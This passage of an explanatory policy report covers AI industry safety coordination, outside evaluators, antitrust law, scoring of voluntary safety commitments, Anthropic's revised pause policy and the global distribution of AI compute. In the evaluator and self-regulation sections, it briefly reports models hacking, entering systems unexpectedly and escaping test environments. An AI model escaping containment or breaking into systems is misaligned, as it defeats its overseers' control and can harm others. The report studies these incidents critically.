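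The detailed accounts of SAFA all date from late September, and the powers they describe are still only planned. By early December none of the three companies appeared to have announced a launch, which is consistent with the reported timetable. Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, had reportedly been approached about becoming chief executive, but the working group had not yet contacted some of its other candidates.

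### From the White House accord to deadlines

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta and Nvidia signed it, although their chief executives had resisted stronger regulation. The accord probably required less of them than SAFA might, because each company can carry it out separately.

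The signatories met officials on 3 December and set deadlines, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

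These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, for example, a journalist could ask each company to name its auditor. But under the reported milestones, each company chooses its own auditor, and the six don't have to use the same minimum standards, so they could all meet every deadline and still be hard to compare.

Another agreement shows how little a joint text can require. On 4 December King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, which his guests from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and other companies had helped to write. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports another, that prudence at the frontier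 is common sense. It would be very hard to show that a company had broken either principle.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab for a long period, with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluator could see how the lab trains models, what its agents do internally and whether managers act on warnings.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why outside investigators need enough time inside a company. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After noticing gaps in the data, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had left after two days, they would have based their report on less complete evidence.

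The main dispute has been over control of publication. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, later cited two unnamed people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. One of them said that Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

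Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a British AI firm that belongs to the consultancy Accenture. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic reserves the right to approve its reports, which weakens the company's promise in the only case where the arrangement has started.

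The labs have secrets to protect. A description of how a model learned to hack might help a competitor train a model to do the same, but readers may need that description to judge the risk. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working at more than one lab at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would also prevent evaluators from comparing labs and make them depend more on a single client.

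A lab can also influence an outside evaluator's report without redacting it. METR and Redwood said that they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that they worried a harsh report might deter labs from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this influenced how they wrote it. A contract that guarantees editorial freedom would not remove that worry, because the lab can still decide whom to invite next time.

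The companies have said less about who pays the evaluators. If a lab both chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to keep the lab happy, as a company's financial auditor does. To avoid this, the labs could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign evaluators from an approved list. SAFA might be that body, since its reported tasks include approving auditors, but evaluators would still have a reason to please the labs if the labs controlled SAFA.

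More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have, at minimum, control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A law could turn these into rights. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California published proposals in November 2026 that include independent monitors in labs. If a state appointed the monitors, a lab that disliked their report could not simply replace them.

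### Antitrust law and the pace of development

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Each lab may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but if three labs agree to delay together, customers can't buy from the one that would have released first, and the labs can keep charging for their older products. Sharing a warning about malware doesn't restrict trade in this way, because it doesn't lead any lab to sell less.

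An agreement among AI labs to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In the 1970s, the main US association of professional engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that antitrust law does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. The labs would have to explain why their case was different.

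In his essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, and compared this to digging a moat. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Two former officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter argued that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety.

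Woodward pointed to a statement that the two agencies issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the agencies said that companies could usually share technical details of attacks and defences without raising antitrust concerns, and distinguished these details from information about prices, costs, output and strategic plans.

The 2014 antitrust guidance from the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission on sharing cybersecurity information works well for much of what the Frontier Model Forum does. Jailbreaks, malicious files and reports on how an agent escaped are close to the kind of information the agencies had in mind. The guidance is much less useful for release dates, training budgets or the speed of research. A common danger threshold is harder to classify, because it is a technical standard that may also delay a product. The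 safest arrangement under antitrust law would be for labs to agree on the test and publish their results, while each decides separately whether to release its model.

The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also describe a planned collaboration to the department and ask whether it would object. Neither would protect companies completely, because customers and state governments can also sue.

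Antitrust law makes it difficult for AI labs to agree to slow down. The agreement itself could be found illegal, and the law also discourages labs from exchanging the information they would need to check each other's compliance. An outside body could collect that information and tell members only whether each had complied. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring every lab to meet the same conditions before release, since companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

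### Objections to self-regulation by the leading labs

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US labs of forming a cartel in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails and argues that the dispute is about who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Standards bodies have given competitors the opportunity to block rival products before. In 1980, a US association that wrote a widely used electrical code was about to vote on allowing plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal, saying plastic was a fire hazard, and won by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies' conduct was open to antitrust claims. The steel makers' argument about fire may have had some merit, but they had a commercial reason to make it, and the voters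 they recruited were not neutral.

Cohere's later conduct supports Gomez's account of what he objects to. In November it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and six other companies. Six governments also backed the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. Cohere was evidently willing to make safety promises alongside the labs it had criticised, in a process those labs did not run.

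Meta opposes any common body. Zuckerberg argues that labs already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace, and that each company should be responsible for its own products. This is partly right, because a lab can lose customers if its agents break into other people's systems, but the lab suffers only part of the damage when its model harms someone else. These incentives have not been enough to keep models contained, since Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all confirmed that models escaped test environments.

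Developers who publish their models' weights have a different complaint. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how they use it. A standard that required both would suit labs that keep their models on their own servers but rule out open models. Leaving open-model developers out of SAFA's first round spares them the cost of compliance for now, but it may also give them little influence over rules that could later apply to them.

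Safety rules can't simply exempt open models, but SAFA could base its thresholds on what a model can do and let developers choose how to meet them. It could also publish drafts for comment and give smaller companies votes. It would have a legal reason to do so, because a 2004 US law limits the antitrust damages that standards bodies face if their procedures are open and balanced. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

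Some critics doubt that another organisation would help. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies mainly to be seen responding to a risk. SAFA could answer this criticism by doing something the Forum does not, such as publicly naming labs that fail to report incidents.

### Chinese companies

No standing company forum on frontier safety appears to include leading labs from both the United States and China. The founders of the Frontier Model Forum and the three companies behind SAFA are all American. Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company, joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 but left in 2020. The Chinese lab Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments alongside US companies, but the commitments did not create a forum where the signatories meet.

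In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up teams to manage risk, test their models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work and support research on frontier safety.

Most of this would be familiar to people at a US lab. The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that the Chinese companies did not promise to define a level of risk at which they would stop. None of the twelve companies in METR's count of published safety frameworks is Chinese either, although researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have written a framework showing what one could contain. The Chinese commitments may not be entirely voluntary, because the alliance works closely with the Chinese government and companies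 in China must already submit many chatbots for official review before offering them to the public.

The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble admitting Chinese members because some of its current members suspect Chinese labs of making many of the attempts to copy their models. US and Chinese labs could more easily begin by coordinating on test methods, since each could run a published protocol on its own models without joining a common organisation or showing the other an unreleased model.

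## Whether commitments made in dialogue are kept

Outsiders can already check some of AI companies' older safety promises. By the end of 2024, companies had published evidence of doing about half of what they had promised the White House from July 2023 onwards. Most of the companies that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework have done so, but six had published nothing by late 2025. Some leading labs have since weakened the strongest promise in their frameworks.

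### Turning a promise into a score

A promise to "protect our models" is too general to score, so researchers divide it into smaller claims that a reader can check. They search for evidence on each claim and score each one. A second person also scores the claims independently, which shows how much the result depends on individual judgement.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

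Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them. That is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, because two people who each awarded points at random to 53% of the items would agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The team settled the remaining scores by discussion and blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

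| Promise | Average score | What affected the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies without such models could earn full marks |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The study also gives 22.9% as the average for protecting weights, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure.

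Vague promises were easy to keep. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children, among other aims, so the researchers gave a point for any constructive step. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

A low score can also mislead, because companies had not promised to publish evidence on most of these points. A lab might guard its weights well but say little about it to avoid helping thieves. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have acted.

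A high score also does not show that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they needed to do that anyway to sell the models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes advice on meeting such commitments, but its members were also the companies with the most safety staff and the most to publish about frontier models.

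### Comparing companies with governments

The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, has scored governments' summit promises for decades. It selects some of the promises from each summit, gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and converts the average into a percentage. G7 members have averaged roughly 75% over the long run.

This doesn't mean that governments keep their word better than AI companies, because the G7 scoring method gives credit for partial compliance. The seven countries and the EU each score 1 for keeping a promise fully, 0 for keeping it partly and −1 for ignoring it. If four keep it fully, three keep it partly and one ignores it, the average is 3/8, or 0.375, which converts to (0.375 + 1)/2, or about 69%. The same conduct would score 50% under a yes-or-no scheme that gave a point only for full compliance.

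The G7's promises on AI can also be very easy to keep. At Hiroshima in 2023, leaders promised to advance international discussions on AI governance, which a government could do by taking part in more talks. A high score on that promise would be weak evidence that the government had made AI safer, or that it had joined the talks because of the promise.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

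The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the signatories promised a document by a deadline. Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

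Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguards could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy it. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

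The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from about the time of the deadline, with a later count from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| What the company did | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published after Seoul and by about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft only) |
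| Published later | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had not published by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The promise cannot explain the three frameworks that came before it, but it probably influenced some of the others. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with published frameworks, while METR's list from around the deadline has eleven. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. The companies were also preparing for European rules, but those did not take effect until August, so they don't explain the rush before the Paris summit.

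The signatories had promised to do more than publish a document. A week after the summit, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that most of the original signatories had not kept every part of the promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta among them, although Meta had published on time.

Mistral's case shows how hard it can be to judge a company from public documents. It may have given the AI Office a framework under the EU's code of practice, but it promised at Seoul to publish one.

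### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, compared twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria, including whether a company set a limit on the risk it would accept and whether someone independent checked its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

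All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, or wrote that they "may consider" a pause. Almost none described how they would look for dangers not yet identified. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

These scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. A more practical benchmark is 54%, the score a company would get by adopting the best existing practice among AI companies on every criterion. That is three times the median. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, but SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for each score, so readers can check for favouritism.

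A company may not follow its safety framework, even if the framework is well written. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Its draft framework had set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final framework, published that August, omitted those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them, but the change made it much harder to say that the model had exceeded xAI's limits.

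The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index considers more than companies' written frameworks. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public information and a survey that five companies completed. The best grade for safety frameworks was a B−, and two companies failed. Mistral, which received a failing grade overall, replied that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own controls. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute also campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

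### Anthropic's promise to pause

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic has explained its change in the most detail.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the models became too capable for the safeguards in place, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

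Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced the earlier commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Earlier policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are inadequate and competitors are close behind, with weak safeguards of their own | Pause | No promise to pause |
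| Safeguards are inadequate and Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay, but only while the lead remains significant |
| All close competitors have shown that they contain catastrophic risk | Pause if its own safeguards are inadequate | Delay until it at least matches their level of safety |

If Anthropic had a clear four-month lead but needed six months to finish its safeguards, the earlier policy would have required it to wait the full six months. The new policy would let it resume once its lead was no longer significant, with at least two months of safety work still to do.

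Anthropic (2026) argued that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone, because less careful competitors would set the pace of development. It gave three further reasons: tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, US politics had turned towards competitiveness, and no company could achieve the strictest safeguards without help from governments. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

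The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

The critics are right on the most important point, that Anthropic removed its promise to pause for the situation where it matters most, when competitors are close and stopping would be expensive. The company already had strong competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the basic problem. It also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed the promise before having to keep it under those conditions.

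The wider conclusion goes too far, because Anthropic had kept demanding parts of the policy. For example, it developed filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to meet its own standard, and applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Its argument about pausing alone is also reasonable, because if competitors carried on, a pause might delay the danger very little and would leave the company with less influence over what they did.

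It is harder to decide whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its reasons, as the commitments required. But the signatories had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, whatever their competitors did. Anthropic would have to argue that permission to change its approach also allowed it to drop that promise. The signatories gave nobody the authority to rule on such disputes.

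The new policy also reverses the default when a lab is unsure about its competitors. In the restraint game, each side kept its promise until it noticed a breach. Anthropic now promises restraint only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are either well behind or handling the risk carefully. If every lab adopted this rule and none could see the others' practices, they might all carry on even though each would have preferred a joint pause.

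In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That matters for employees who might argue for a pause, but competitors cannot rely on the company to do so.

### What helps when nobody can impose a penalty

Precise wording makes a broken promise easier to recognise. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of safety tests three days later than its policy required, and its policy page still includes this admission (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody could have identified the delay if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". But the company responded by extending the testing interval from three months to six, so precision can lead a company to relax a promise as well as to keep it.

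At the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. The summit's public statement did not say when or in what form testers would get access. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

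Regular reports would help outsiders check whether companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish what they have done and what they changed because of it. The second part would help outsiders judge whether the commitment made a difference. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate, but outsiders could investigate a specific claim about a new test or a delayed release more easily than a general statement of support.

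Anthropic's new policy requires a risk report every three to six months and provides for an outside review of the company's procedures about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its models are safe, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had kept its procedural promises without endorsing its decision to release a model. An outside review of the risk report itself is required only if the model is highly capable and the company has removed so much from the public version of the report that readers can't judge the risk.

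Outside checks should also help others notice a breach sooner, which the restraint game suggests is important. But there is little direct evidence yet on how much these checks change labs' behaviour, partly because arrangements such as embedded evaluators are new. The World Internet Conference group wants governments to coordinate checks so that people can compare companies' commitments over time. It found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were still relatively weak on verification and compliance.

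### How a voluntary framework became a legal duty

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its framework. This makes the main promise from Seoul a legal duty for the largest developers covered by Californian law.

Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, similarly describes company frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but it is plausible because legislators could see in the companies' documents what a framework might contain.

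The Seoul summit itself does little to explain California's decision, whose timing follows a dispute within the state much more closely than it follows the summits. State senator Scott Wiener published an outline for an AI safety law in September 2023, before even the Bletchley summit. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, he introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety protocol. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then proposed SB 53, with lighter duties.

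The pattern across governments also fits domestic politics better. The US federal government endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement but has not passed a comparable law, while California, which was not a party to it, has. Of the summit's two hosts, South Korea passed an AI law in December 2024 with safety duties for developers of the largest systems, but Britain has no equivalent. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, but they had settled its main contents months earlier.

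Dialogue probably helped in a smaller way. Because of the Seoul deadline, more companies already had a framework when California's legislators considered SB 53. A requirement to publish one would place little extra burden on those companies, so they had less reason to oppose it. Testing this would require comparing how companies with and without frameworks lobbied on the bill.

The law gives companies a stronger reason to keep their written commitments, but it may also discourage them from making demanding ones. A company that says it "will" pause at a certain threshold could be fined if it doesn't, while one that says it "may consider" a pause would face much less risk. Legislators could remove the advantage of vague wording by setting the threshold themselves, but they would first need a test that reliably shows when a model has reached it.

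## Who holds the world's AI compute

A promise to test or pause frontier models matters most when it comes from those with enough compute to build one. About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. American companies also design nearly all the chips, but they depend on a few firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to make them.

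### From lithography machines to data centres

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers. Six stages matter most for frontier models. The estimates of how long a rival would need are mainly about China, which is trying hardest to replace foreign suppliers.

| Stage | Leading firms | Latest share | How long a rival would need |
|---|---|---|---|
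| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All of the most advanced machines | Until about 2030 for first chips, if a Chinese prototype succeeds |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost every leading AI chip | Years; no firm date for matching TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all | Until about 2028, on a hopeful estimate |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over 60% of computing power | Beyond 2030 |
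| Cloud companies | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle (US) | 71% of computing power | Depends on getting chips |
| Data centres | Sites in the United States | 72% of computing power supplied since 2022 | Months to a few years, given chips and electricity |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists ASML as the only supplier of machines that use it. ASML does not ship them to China. In 2023 a Shanghai company announced a machine for much coarser patterns, but it has never gone into use, according to the market commentator Shayne Heffernan in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. In December 2025 Reuters described a Chinese prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought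 2030 was a realistic date for a working chip. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to machines that made chips for sale.

TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Other manufacturers can't quickly take over, because new factories take years to build. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of compute this year. SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI chips with older equipment. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

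High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI considers it the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a recent type in small quantities, and *Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, predicts that China will no longer need foreign suppliers for the next type by 2028. Epoch AI is less hopeful about volume and estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

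Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations generously assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Its article argues for keeping export controls, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is similar, at slightly under 4%.

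Data centres are the easiest stage to copy. In 2024 xAI opened a large one in an existing factory building in Memphis about four months after starting work. China can also build quickly, and is adding far more electricity. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7% of the estimated computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

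### Shares by country

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) draws on public information about more than 500 large AI computing clusters. By May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance in this data and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity and could not include clusters that their owners kept secret. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

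Epoch AI's newer estimate uses customs records to track where advanced AI chips go after Taiwan, where nearly all of them are sent for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI then adds an estimate of China's own production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains the method. The American share of each year's new computing power was 60–63% from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the figures. It rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker models.

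Customs records can be badly wrong when traders hide a shipment's destination. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

### Shares by company

Another Epoch AI dataset assigns chips to the companies that own them, using sales figures, company statements and analysts' estimates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

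Frontier labs don't necessarily own the chips they use. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the dataset credits these chips to the cloud companies. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. Much of it runs other services, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts for Google's and Meta's users.

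| Dataset | What it counts | China's share | What it misses in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (2025) | Large clusters with public information | 15% | Clusters that owners keep secret |
| Chip imports (2026) | Chips by destination, plus Chinese production | About 10% | Shipments with false records; chips rented abroad |
| Chip owners (2026) | Chips by owning company | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips; chips rented abroad |

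China's ownership figure is the easiest to correct. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak output of one Nvidia H100. Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share by about three percentage points, to roughly 8%, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 13%.

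Chinese labs also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter article from November 2026, estimates that these chips make up about a fifth of China's compute supply and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because the rented chips are in larger clusters. In April, before it changed its model, ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third, so the estimate is still rough.

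China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures electrical power, and gets about 11%. Chinese companies' chips do less computing per watt, so counting watts makes their share look larger.

### Three meanings of holding compute

The Emirati company G42 has been building a data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and Oracle to operate using Nvidia chips. The Emirates could cut off its electricity, the American operators can decide who uses the centre, and the US government can restrict the supply of replacement chips.

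This site would count as the Emirates' in the cluster and import datasets compared above, but in the ownership dataset it would count as belonging to whichever company owns the chips.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate these meanings into three levels: how much AI compute is located in a country, where the companies that own the data centres are based, and where the chip designers are based. They examined nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, that together have about 70% of the world market. They listed each provider's cloud regions (groups of large, connected data centres) and recorded whether customers could rent AI chips there.

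ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries. Only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had weaker ones.

The list of countries is much shorter when regions are grouped by the nationality of their owners. The New York Times, drawing on the same research, reported that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. American companies, above all Nvidia, designed the chips used in most regions. The count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, and it leaves out private data centres such as Colossus 2. It is therefore better evidence of which countries have any AI compute than of how much they have.

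Liu and Turobov found similar gaps elsewhere in the supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Companies based in Vietnam are linked to one position, while four are located there. Neither a company link nor a territorial link proves that a government controls the activity.

### How concentrated compute is

The Herfindahl index measures concentration by squaring each holder's share and adding the results. It is 1 if one holder has everything and 0.5 if two holders have half each. US antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18.

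With shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, the two countries contribute 0.72² + 0.10² = 0.528 to the index. The other 18% adds almost nothing if many countries share it and 0.18² = 0.032 if one country has it all, so the index is between 0.53 and 0.56. Pilz and colleagues' older cluster data, with shares of 75% and 15%, give at least 0.585. A later count of 482 clusters in Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* gives at least 0.61.

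| How capacity is assigned | Largest share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the chips went | United States, 72% | 0.53–0.56 |
| Home country of the owner | United States, 71–95% | 0.51 to about 0.9 |
| Company that owns the chips | Google, about 25% | About 0.12 |
| Company that designed the chips | Nvidia, about 60% | 0.40–0.44 |
| Home country of the designer | United States, about 95% or more | About 0.9 or more |

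The range for the owner's home country is wide because Epoch AI's published totals do not identify the owners of about 24% of the world's capacity. The US share would be 71% if none of these owners were American and 95% if all of them were. Some, including CoreWeave, are certainly American. If half of the unidentified capacity were American-owned, the index would be about 0.69.

The figure for companies that own compute assumes that the four large American owners besides Google are equal in size and that everyone else is small. Compute looks far less concentrated by company than by country because several rivals share the American total. The figure for chip designers uses shares of 60% for Nvidia and 20% for Google, whose chips provided about 4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. The dataset leaves out smaller Chinese designers, so the American share of chip design may be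 slightly too high.

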